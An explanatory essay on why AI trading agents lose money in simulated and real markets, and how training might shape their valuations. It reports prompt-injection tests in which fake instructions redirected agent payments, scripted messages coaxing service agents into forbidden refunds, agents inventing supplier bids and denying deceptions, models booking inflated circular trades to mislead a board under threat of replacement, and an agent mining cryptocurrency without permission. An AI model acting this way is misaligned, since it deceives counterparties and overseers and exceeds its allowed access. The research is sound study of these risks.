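Money pumps should be most common in markets where many agents trade, bargain and adapt to one another. Several groups have built such markets for AI agents, most of them simulated and one with real goods. In each market, some agents did worse than others, but consistent exchange rates would not have prevented most of the losses.

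A loss can have four causes, which call for different remedies:

| Cause of loss | What happens | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent valuation | The agent accepts a series of trades that leaves it with less than it had | Consistent exchange rates |
| Weaker bargaining | The agent gains from a deal, but less than a better negotiator would | Better offers and more patience |
| Missing information | The agent accepts a deal it would refuse if it knew more | Searching, inspecting, or working out what the seller stands to gain |
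| Deception or manipulation | The counterparty supplies false facts, or text that the agent mistakes for instructions | Checking claims and ignoring orders from strangers |

### Weaker bargaining

The experiment with real goods was Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which ran for a week in December 2025 among 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An agent with a $100 budget then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for each person without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and people exchanged the goods sold in one of them. In that version, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, each person had an even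 chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus.

Many items sold in more than one version of the experiment, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus agents earned $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. A broken folding bike with the same owner and buyer sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Anthropic warns that the averages may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if Opus agents also found better opportunities. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

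These results aren't evidence that the Haiku agents had inconsistent valuations. If the bike's owner would have accepted $30, both prices were a gain for the owner, and the Haiku agent merely left the buyer $27 more. An agent with consistent valuations that always sells above them and buys below them can't be money-pumped, however badly it haggles.

A simulated market with newer models produced larger differences. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximize its own net income. Eight models took turns running one roaster, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The most profitable roaster was also Claude Sonnet 5.5, at a higher reasoning setting. Its offers to farmers averaged 15% below the asking price, compared with 2% to 9% for the other models. It paid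 about $4 a kilogram for unroasted coffee, while the others paid $5 to $7.

Much of this roaster's success came at the farmers' expense. The two farms together earned $3,100 in its runs, and roughly $5,000 to $13,000 when other models ran the roaster. Sugiura and colleagues point out that this tactic worked because the farmers had only two buyers. That fits Laibson and Yariv's result that competition protects consumers from money pumps, although the farmers here lost through weak bargaining, not a money pump.

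Weaker counterparties raised profits mainly for the stronger agents. In 30-day runs, Sugiura and colleagues replaced the model behind the other five firms with a weaker one, Qwen3.8-Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5's profit rose from about $4,300 to $7,900, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from about $3,000 to $7,400. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro earned almost the same as before.

### Losses that nobody notices

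People with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by agents running Haiku, the weaker model, 4.06 on average and deals by Opus agents 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they ranked their results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 ranked Opus's higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that chance could easily produce.

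People are unlikely to correct a loss they don't notice. The bike's owner would normally see only the $38 sale, because the $65 sale took place in a parallel market that exists only in an experiment. An owner who thinks $38 was fair has no reason to complain, write better instructions or switch to another model. Training a developer's next model on ratings like these would hardly favor the better negotiator. Competition between agents wouldn't correct the problem either, because customers wouldn't know which agent to leave.

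A money pump would leave clearer evidence, because the agent would end up with the same goods and less money, although a small loss could still go unnoticed. Developers can detect either kind of loss more easily than users, because they can run the same market several times with different agents and compare the prices, as Anthropic did. Training on that comparison would reward better bargaining, whether or not it also made the agent's valuations consistent.

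### Missing information

One Project Deal agent, which had only the information from a short interview, bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. In other experiments, the counterparty used information that the agent lacked.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets for expert services such as car repair or medicine. In each market, GPT-5.1 plays four experts and four customers. A customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and fixes small problems, and an expensive one costs $6 and fixes both kinds. A solved problem is worth $10 to the customer, who can instead stay out of the market and receive $1.60.

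If no rule prevents it, a selfish expert does best by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher of its two prices. A customer who expects this will gain, on average,

(1/2) × $10 − p

where p is the higher price. Prices are in whole dollars, so buying beats staying away only if p is at most $3. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to maximize their own payoff over 16 rounds, p settled at around $4 to $6, and almost all customers bought from the fourth round on. At $5, a cheated customer gains nothing on average.

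Giving customers more information didn't reliably help them. The four customers in a market earned a total of $55 on average when they could recognize each expert from one round to the next, and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying away. The effect reversed with experts that had no stated objective. Customers then earned $184 when they could recognize the experts and $103 when they couldn't.

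These customers had a record of their past payments and results, but they focused mainly on how low the prices were. They didn't use an expert's profit on each treatment to work out whether the expert had reason to cheat. Like the students in Loomes and colleagues' auctions, they learned about single prices but not how prices relate to each other.

Agents can also lose by not collecting freely available information. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or contractor, message the businesses' agents and pay for one of the proposals they receive. The customers' agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third rarely or never. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by improving its offer.

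When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Both date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may compare offers more carefully.

In financial markets, the most valuable information may be what other traders are about to do. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, recreated a laboratory market in which six agents forecast the price of an asset. Their average forecast for the next period determines the current price:

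price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the asset's average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the dividends are worth. Agents earn up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast, and none if they are off by seven or more.

Saxena and colleagues tested two stronger models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, each in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which tends to extrapolate trends and create bubbles. Both stronger models began by forecasting a price of 60 and stopped when the price moved away from it. Gemini predicted what the other agents would forecast and earned an average of 535.5 points per period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents in its market. GPT-5 Mini at first mixed trend-following with its estimate of the asset's true value. It earned 320.1 points, less than the 405.8 of the Qwen agents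 around it.

Saxena and colleagues describe Gemini as exploiting less sophisticated agents, but it didn't take points from them, since each agent earns points for its own accuracy. The more relevant result is that an agent that kept forecasting 60, the correct valuation, would have earned nothing during a bubble. When other traders are all wrong in the same direction, adapting to them can move an agent away from a sound and steady valuation.

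### Deception and manipulated instructions

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online store in which GPT-4o ran both the sellers and the buyers. The platform fixed the prices, and sellers chose each product's real and advertised quality. An honest sale of a good product earned the seller $4. Passing off a poor product as a good one earned $6 and cost the buyer $4. At first, buyers could punish this only by leaving bad ratings.

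Without being told to, the sellers planned to exploit known weaknesses in the rating system. When asked about their plans, all of them said they intended to cheat near the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. In about 63% of the answers, sellers planned to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity.

In another version, sellers could back their claims with a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a claim and won the deposit if the claim was false. A seller caught cheating lost $2 on the sale. Deceptive sales fell from about 46 per run to 14, or from 13% of all sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers earned more. But the deposits had little effect when sellers received messages about a price war.

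The sellers lied about what they were selling, so consistent valuations would not have protected these buyers. The deposits helped by making it worthwhile to check the sellers' claims.

A counterparty can also try to give an agent orders, and the agent may confuse these with its owner's instructions because a language model reads both as text. Bansal and colleagues tested business descriptions that contained fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors, or text posing as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the false instructions often redirected all payments to the business that used them.

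Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested whether customers could talk AI service agents into refunds and other concessions that company policy forbade. The test used 100 scripted messages across ten kinds of service and five models. Success rates varied widely, and the messages worked most often against airline support agents and against agents running DeepSeek v3.2. The agents had no tools and replied only once, so the rates measure how often they agreed to a concession, not how much money a company would lose.

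Agents also deceive one another for profit. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines. According to Futurism, Claude steered rivals toward expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes another run in which Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and broke agreements with its rivals. Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182.

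### Has anyone pumped an AI agent?

No counterparty in these experiments ran a money pump, a cycle of trades that leaves the agent with a loss and nothing in return. This is only weak evidence that agents are safe from money pumps, because the researchers weren't testing for them and most of the markets didn't allow such cycles. The customers in Magentic Marketplace and the online store could only buy, Erlei and Meub's customers couldn't resell a treatment, and Saxena and colleagues' agents only made forecasts.

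CoffeeBench allowed circular trades, since any firm could buy from or sell to any other. In the main experiment, no model running the first roaster traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. Circular trades between the two appeared only in two separate 30-day experiments, where the researchers told both roasters that the board would replace them if they missed a target, which was $20,000 of revenue in one experiment and $8,000 of net income in the other.

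Under the revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, more than 30 times what consumers would pay. Each would book $30,000 of revenue and have as much coffee as before, and their debts to each other would cancel out. Such trades occurred in all three runs when the rival was another copy of GPT-6 Astra, in all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro and in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused. Adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud, stopped the inflated trades between copies of GPT-6 Astra. Similar trades occurred under the net-income target, but they became rare when the simulation wrote down overpriced stock at the end of the run.

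These circular trades deceived the board, but they weren't money pumps because neither roaster took anything from the other. They show that a current model can think of a circular trade on the first day if it has a reason to. The absence of money pumps is therefore more likely due to a lack of opportunity or profit than a lack of ingenuity.

Language models also show the inconsistencies that a money pump needs. Some agents estimate what their users want by asking a language model how much the user would pay for various things. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with one another. For example, a user who would pay $20 for one item and $8 for another should be willing to pay $12 to swap the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize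 the models' answers.

Suppose the model's figure for the swap is only $5, and an agent is willing to buy, sell and swap at the model's figures. A counterparty could sell the agent the more expensive item for $20, pay it $5 to swap that item for the cheaper one, and then buy the cheaper one back for $8. The agent would end up $7 poorer, with neither item.

Economists can estimate from purchase records how much a consumer could have lost to a money pump. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a consumer pays $11 for one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost $8. Another time, the consumer pays $9 for the second basket when the first would have cost $7. A trader who could store or borrow the goods might buy each basket when it was cheap and sell it to the consumer when they wanted it. The trader would pay $15 and collect $20, so the consumer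 could have lost a quarter of what they spent.

Researchers could look for similar patterns in CoffeeBench, since Sugiura and colleagues published the full records of their agents' actions. Any such analysis would have to account for changes in stock and demand, because a roaster may have good reason to pay more for beans before a festival than after it.

### Cheaper ways to profit from an agent

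An adversary usually has easier ways to make money than a money pump. In the earlier example with a 5% loss per transfer, the counterparty spent $50 to learn the agent's rates, then earned 85 cents from three trades. In Project Deal, a better negotiator gained $2.68 from a single sale. The 85 cents is an invented figure, so the exact comparison means little, but better bargaining also requires much less, since the other agent doesn't have to be inconsistent, own anything it can resell, or trade a second time. Lying about quality, replying first and inserting false instructions can also make money in one trade.

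Such losses give agents reason to become more suspicious, to check claims and to bargain better. But suspicion alone can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. In Erlei and Meub's one-round markets with no rules against fraud, customers avoided selfish experts entirely, so they weren't cheated but neither side gained from trade. When the rules required experts to solve the customer's problem, every customer bought.

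Developers may train agents to check counterparties' claims even if users never notice the losses, because benchmarks now measure the results. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version of the vending test with adversarial suppliers, so a model that accepts bad quotes will score lower.

Better bargaining could move an agent partway toward a common valuation, although none of these skills requires one. To negotiate well, an agent has to know the lowest price it should accept. In one CoffeeBench run, GPT-6 Astra wrote a script that accepted offers of at least $44 a kilogram for roasted specialty coffee and $14.50 for ordinary roasted coffee. While the script used those figures, the agent valued a kilogram of specialty coffee at about three kilograms of ordinary coffee in every sale, however the buyer worded the offer.

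The script was probably meant to save effort, since it also paid bills and listed unsold stock. If so, automating routine decisions may make agents more consistent even when no adversary is present. But the script covered only coffee. None of these markets let agents trade compute or access, and CoffeeBench didn't charge agents for the compute they used, although running the roaster for 90 days cost between about $2 and $156 in model fees, depending on the model.

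### When pumping pressure would be strongest

Five conditions would make money pumps more profitable or more likely to change the agent:

- Repeated dealings let a counterparty recover the cost of learning the agent's rates.
- Visible preferences reduce that cost.
- Bargaining lets the counterparty tailor its prices to one agent.
- Several resources that the agent can both buy and sell make a circle of trades possible.
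- Learning from losses turns a loss into pressure to change.

The simulated and real markets met these conditions to different degrees. The table leaves out visible preferences, which are harder to compare.

| | Repeated dealings | Bargaining | Agents can buy and sell several goods | Agents remember past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Possible, within a week | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
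| Magentic Marketplace | No | Yes | No | No |
| Erlei and Meub's expert services | 16 rounds | No | No | Yes |
| Lei and colleagues' online store | Many rounds | No | No | Yes |
| CoffeeBench | 90 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI agents may reveal their preferences more readily than people do. One Project Deal agent, looking for a bicycle, said it had up to $100 to spend on the right one. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) studied systems that match people to jobs or schools based on reported preferences, and found that agents reported theirs truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments. Honesty is usually safe in such systems, but an agent that was equally open with a seller would reveal its exchange rates without the seller having to infer them.

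CoffeeBench came closest to meeting all the conditions, but its agents had a single goal, net income in dollars. That gave them a common measure for everything they traded and probably made them less likely to value things inconsistently. A stronger test would give agents separate supplies of money, compute and access, let them trade all three, and judge them on a task that uses these resources.

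Even then, the pressure might not last long, because repeated dealings and memory help the agent as well as the counterparty. An agent that remembers its trades can notice that it is buying back what it just sold. Unlike the people in Chu and Chu's experiment, it could then stop the losses by refusing to trade, without changing any of its exchange rates.

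## What agents meet in training

Losing money in those markets had no lasting effect on the agents' values, because the researchers didn't train the models on the results. Much of agents' training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Training can discourage losing trades only if they lower the model's score.

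A model may learn nothing even from a loss that lowers its score, because common training methods compare several attempts at the same task. NVIDIA used 16 attempts per task for its Nemotron 3.5 Super model, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). If all 16 attempts lose a dollar in the same circle of trades, the loss doesn't change how they compare with each other.

### The main training environments

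An environment is the setting in which a model attempts its training tasks, such as a folder of code or a copy of a website. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. They report that mathematics and coding environments came first and that office work, such as filing expense reports, is now a major area of growth.

| Environment | Who is on the other side? | Do they gain if the agent loses? | What can the agent exchange? |
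|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Nobody | No | Nothing, though it uses up compute |
| Research | Nobody | No | Nothing, though it uses up compute |
| Computer use | Sometimes a simulated shop | No | Money for goods at posted prices |
| Customer service | Simulated customers | Usually not | The company's goods, through its order system |
| Negotiation and market games | Other agents | Often | Money for one good, or several goods for one another |

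Coding and research make up most of the agent tasks in the counts that some laboratories publish. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 85,267 agent tasks, and about 95% of them involve searching for information, fixing software or running code to solve a problem. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 90,000 coding tasks and 50,000 general ones. In a typical coding task, the agent edits files and runs commands, using processor time that it can't sell, and automated tests determine the score.

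Research tasks are similar. The search agent in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) earned its reward by matching a reference answer exactly. NVIDIA also built a finance environment, in which the agent searches company filings to answer an analyst's questions and has no money to spend.

Computer-use environments sometimes include prices. *MintAct* (2026) describes about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 simulated phone and desktop environments, with a language model judging success. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of Airbnb in which the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing. No host earns more if the agent picks the wrong one. *Let It Flow* (2025), on Alibaba's ROME agent, describes a simulated shop where the agent places orders. The developers checked that it had bought a product with the right attributes.

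In customer-service environments, the agent does deal with another party. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), it helps simulated customers of a fictional computer-parts seller, and graders score it against a list of criteria. A customer who talked the agent into an unjustified refund would gain from its mistake. But developers have mostly made simulated users harder to understand rather than greedier. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders the methods by the users they simulate, from cooperative to vague, then emotional, then those with lasting personalities. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulators to play the user, also covers persuasion, where the two sides may want different things.

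None of these environments gives a counterparty both the means and a reason to run a money pump. Laboratories may use others they haven't described. Barber and Denain found that the market for environments is largely closed to outsiders and that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

### Training in a market: Agent Bazaar

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, built two simulated markets with counterparties and trained a model in both.

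In the first market, five firms sell one good to 50 simulated consumers. Each firm starts with $500, pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads, and sets its own price. Consumers compare a few firms and buy from the cheapest, and a firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently. Before any training, the researchers ran this market for 365 days with existing models. When consumers compared three firms, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 and none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failing firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. With Gemini, the surviving firm then charged more than three times its cost.

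Selling below cost resembles a two-step money pump. A firm that buys a unit for $1 and sells it for 90 cents ends up with the same goods it started with and 10 cents less. But a firm might knowingly accept that loss to outlast its rivals, so the loss alone doesn't show that its valuations are inconsistent.

In the second market, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers. One fraudster runs several of the seller accounts and gains directly from buyers' losses by advertising poor cars as good ones. It replaces an account when its rating falls too low. When the fraudster ran nine of the 12 accounts, it took between 10% and 17% of sales revenue, depending on which model the buyers used.

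Karten and colleagues combined the results of both markets into one score:

Score = ¼ × [(1 − b)(1 − v) + d(1 − f) + m + p]

Here b is the share of firms that go bankrupt, v is how much prices fluctuate, d is the share of fraud that buyers detect, f is the share of purchases that are fraudulent, m is the market's survival rate, and p is the agent's profit. All six run from 0 to 1. Only p measures the agent's own gain, and no term measures whether its valuations are consistent.

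The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, against copies of itself that they left unchanged. As it improved, they gave it fewer cooperative firms to trade alongside and more fraudulent accounts to detect.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that survive | 21% | 87% |
| Fraudulent sellers detected | 88% | 92% |
| Combined score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The trained model had the highest combined score of 20 models, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60, although the others hadn't trained in these markets. It also helped its untrained rivals, whose survival rate rose from zero to 68%. Fraud detection improved only slightly, and the buyer was also cautious with honest sellers.

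In the first market, losses did feed into training, and the agent settled on a price of about $2. But the prompt already prohibited these firms from selling below cost, so training may mainly have taught the model to follow that instruction. Each market also had only one kind of good, and buyers couldn't resell their cars. The agent could therefore learn to keep its prices up and distrust sellers, but neither market tested its exchange rates among several resources.

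### Bargaining for a reward

A profit-seeking opponent doesn't teach an agent to avoid losses if the agent's reward ignores those losses. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to haggle over a single item, where each side had a private limit on what it should accept. Training on example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains from trade but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a stronger model then brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the gains.

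Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss. A seller whose limit was $50 could accept $45 and score no worse than if it had refused. They recommend an explicit penalty for deals that break the agent's own limit.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a buyer to negotiate a price with a model that plays the seller. Bargaining over one item can't create a circle of trades through three resources.

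*Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that comes much closer to the money-pump argument. The model learns by playing against a copy of itself, a method called self-play. The two copies trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and ore for up to ten turns. Each player has private values for the five goods, and the one whose holdings are worth more at the end wins. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so each player gains from the other's losses.

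Self-play tended to stall in this game because nearly every match came to end the same way, which left no difference between attempts for the model to learn from. Wang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that detects this and gives extra credit to attempts with a rare outcome. They trained models with four and eight billion parameters and tested them against other companies' models.

| Win rate | Smaller model | Larger model |
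|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 6% |
| After training, with the usual values | 32% | 32% |
| After training, with random values and shorter games | 15% | 17% |

In the usual game, the goods keep the same ranking from match to match, so ore always ranks above wheat, for example. For the last row, the researchers drew new values for every match and cut the limit from ten turns to six. The shorter games may explain part of the drop, but it would also fit the models having memorized what each good was usually worth. If so, they learned one scale for five particular goods, which wouldn't help them value anything else consistently.

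The game gives agents only a weak incentive to avoid circular trades. An agent that loses a little in a circular trade but still wins the match gets the full reward, and ten turns leave little time to complete one. Players also receive the values of their goods at no effort, so the game rewards them for using a scale of value rather than working one out. An agent with a budget, a quota and a login usually isn't given the value of each.

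Games of this kind may become more common in training because they are easy to score and developers can generate as many as they want. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new two-player games from three templates, one of them a negotiation over resources in which players' values are private. This produced 336 variants, counting the three original games. Training on them raised a small model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5% to 64.9%, but the researchers didn't test whether it traded more consistently. If the values changed in every match, the model couldn't rely on a memorized ranking of goods, and training would push it harder to compare them by their stated values.

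### How charges for compute set exchange rates

Buchanan and Foster trained a model to use a chosen exchange rate, but an ordinary reward can also set one. Suppose the reward for a task is

R = S − λT

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, T is the number of tokens used, in thousands, and λ is the charge per thousand. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a common measure of compute.) The agent does best by spending another thousand tokens whenever this raises its chance of success by more than λ. If λ is 0.02, a thousand tokens are worth two percentage points of success.

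If the reward also deducted 0.04 for each dollar spent, a thousand tokens would be worth 50 cents. A developer who used both deductions in every task would teach the agent the same exchange rate between money and compute throughout, even though the agent had never traded one for the other.

But if the charges differ between tasks, training can teach a separate rate for each task. Suppose an agent fixes bugs and searches the web, and each check of its work uses 2,000 tokens in either task. The first check raises its chance of success by 20 points, the second by 10, the third by 5 and the fourth by 2. The developer charges 2 points per thousand tokens for bug fixes and 6 for searches, so the agent loses 4 points for each check on a bug fix and 12 for each check on a search.

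| | Bug fix | Web search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate rates:** checks made | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Success gained | 35 points | 20 points | 55 points |
| Reward gained, after the charge | 23 points | 8 points | 31 points |
| **One common rate:** checks made | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Success gained | 30 points | 30 points | 60 points |
| Reward gained, after the charge | 22 points | 6 points | 28 points |

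Using a common rate would produce more success from the same 8,000 tokens but earn less reward in both tasks, so training would push the agent away from it. The resulting waste is the same as when an agent splits a shared budget badly, except that here training rewards it.

The agent can learn separate rates only if it can tell which charge applies. If it couldn't, and the two tasks were equally common, it would face an average charge of 8 points per check and learn to make two checks in each task. A model could easily tell bug fixes from web searches.

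Researchers already use charges that vary in this way:

- *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes tool calls only above an allowance that grows with the task. A task that needs four calls allows six, so a seventh call costs reward there but would be free in a task that needs ten.
- *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) puts more weight on saving tool calls when the model usually answers a question correctly, and less when it usually fails. As the model improves, the charge for the same question can therefore rise.
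- *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) measures spending as a fraction of the budget stated in the prompt. If using the whole budget cost 20 points, a call would cost 2 points with a budget of ten calls and half a point with a budget of 40.

These differences can be reasonable when tasks have separate budgets, and developers also have a practical reason to keep them. *Synthesize and Reward* reports that removing the penalty with its adjustable allowance lowered the model's combined benchmark results by about nine points.

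Agents that read their budget from the prompt learn a general rule for setting the rate rather than a separate habit for each task. The budget-aware agents showed this by adapting to budgets and environments they hadn't met in training. The rate then depends on whoever writes the budget into the prompt.

Some training doesn't penalize agents for the resources they use. NVIDIA gave its coding and search agent two hours per attempt, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes no penalty for using all of it. For questions about videos, the reward for a correct answer fell by up to 5% as the reasoning grew from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and fell no further beyond that. NVIDIA then trained a single model to imitate several specialists, each on its own kind of task. That model could have picked up the specialists' different trade-offs between reward and resource use.

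If neural networks tend toward simple solutions, as Ngo suggests, training on many tasks together might favor a common rate. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on the full set of environments at once, partly to stop the model from getting worse at individual tasks. But a single rate works well only if prices are similar across tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents trained in a single type of environment tend to overfit its reward, so a rate learned in one environment may not suit another.

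Whether an agent has to compare the costs of its tools also depends on how developers divide its budget. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), all tools draw on one budget, and an agent that exceeds it gets no reward. If one tool costs $1 per call and another costs $3, the agent has to treat three calls to the first as equal to one call to the second. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) instead shows the agent a separate balance for each tool. The agent can't use what it saves on one tool for another, so it doesn't need an exchange rate between them. Both methods guide an existing model without retraining it, but developers could use either kind of budget in a training reward.

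Penalties for tokens, steps and tool calls put compute on the same scale as task success, but they don't cover access. In most environments, the agent already has the permissions it needs. To learn what a login is worth, the agent would have to give up something to get one, or finish a task without one.

Agents can also turn compute into money during training, even when their reward includes no prices. Alibaba's ROME agent, for example, used some of its training hardware for unauthorized cryptocurrency mining.

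### How lessons from deployment return to training

A deployed agent's losses can still affect later models if the developer trains on them. Barber and Denain note that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn user data into training tasks. If a company found in its logs that its agents often bought database passes for $17 and resold them for $16, it could recreate those offers in a training environment and score the agent on what it had left. The company would first have to check that the agents hadn't used the passes before reselling them.

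What the next model learns depends on how the developer responds. After the mining incident, the ROME team collected the logs, sorted the unsafe behavior into categories, and built training tasks that tempted the agent to break rules, along with examples of safe solutions. An agent trained this way may learn not to turn compute into money without permission, but it wouldn't learn how many dollars an hour of compute is worth.

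Developers already run this kind of loop on test results. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes using each new model's failures to choose the training tasks for the next one. In *EAU* (2026), coding agents read the training logs and propose or make changes to the training system. The same tools could search deployment records for losses that users had not reported, such as the weak bargains in Project Deal, but someone would have to decide that such losses matter.

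Losses can also count when a developer chooses between models. NVIDIA chose one of its specialist models partly by benchmark results, and a developer could similarly release the version that lost the least in a simulated market. But selection provides much less information than training. Picking the best of eight versions provides at most three bits, while each update of NVIDIA's coding and search agent drew on 1,024 scored attempts. Selection might favor a version that loses less money overall, but it could hardly correct one inconsistent exchange rate among hundreds.

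A developer can also stop a loss without changing the model. Blocking the resale of passes takes one line in a payment system and works immediately, while retraining takes time and may make the model worse at something else. If the developer blocks resale, the next model may have the same inconsistent rates, and the logs will no longer show any losses from them.

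## What payment records show about how often deployed agents trade

The pressure from losses depends on how often deployed agents trade with counterparties who could exploit them. Most payment methods are private, so outsiders can't count these trades. But one method records every payment on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read.

### How x402 works

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for something on the web without a card or an account. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced it in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that engineers reserved in the 1990s for online payments that never caught on. A purchase has four steps:

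1. The agent requests something from a server, such as the result of a database query.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed authorization to transfer that amount from its wallet.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorization and submits it to the blockchain, which moves the money to the seller. The facilitator usually pays the network fee.

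A developer funds the wallet beforehand, and the agent can then spend the money without a person approving each purchase. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* reports, for example, that Firecrawl charges one cent per query for collecting data from websites, and that other companies sell browser sessions and generated images. Levine bought the data for the article through x402 for $0.47.

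With x402, buyers pay for each use of these services, which might otherwise require a subscription or a login. An agent that often makes such payments could learn what some kinds of access are worth in dollars, even if nobody ever exploits the agent.

### What lies behind 138 million payments

By the third quarter of 2026, x402 had carried more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) took these figures from a report by Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company. The report also found that the median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

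The number of payments is a poor measure of trade because payments are cheap to fake. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days to June 23, 2026. They estimated the network fees at about $355,583 in total, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment, and the facilitators paid these fees. Sellers also have a reason to inflate the count, since a public index ranks services by the number of completed payments.

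The usual signs of fake trading are regular timing, identical tiny amounts and a shared source of funds. These signs don't work for agent payments, because a genuine agent is a machine that may pay the same tenth of a cent at regular intervals thousands of times, often with money from a company that funds many agents.

Ling and colleagues used a test they call value closure, which checks whether the money ever reaches someone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They traced how each wallet got its money, whom it paid, and where sellers sent the money they received. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder or had suspiciously similar addresses, then sorted the payments.

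| | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious:** a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| **Internal:** payer and seller belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| **Unattributed:** the money reaches someone outside any group the researchers identified | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one seller address, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

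These circular payments aren't money pumps, because when a wallet pays itself, only the facilitator loses anything. Like the inflated coffee sales in CoffeeBench, they increase a number that other people use to judge a business.

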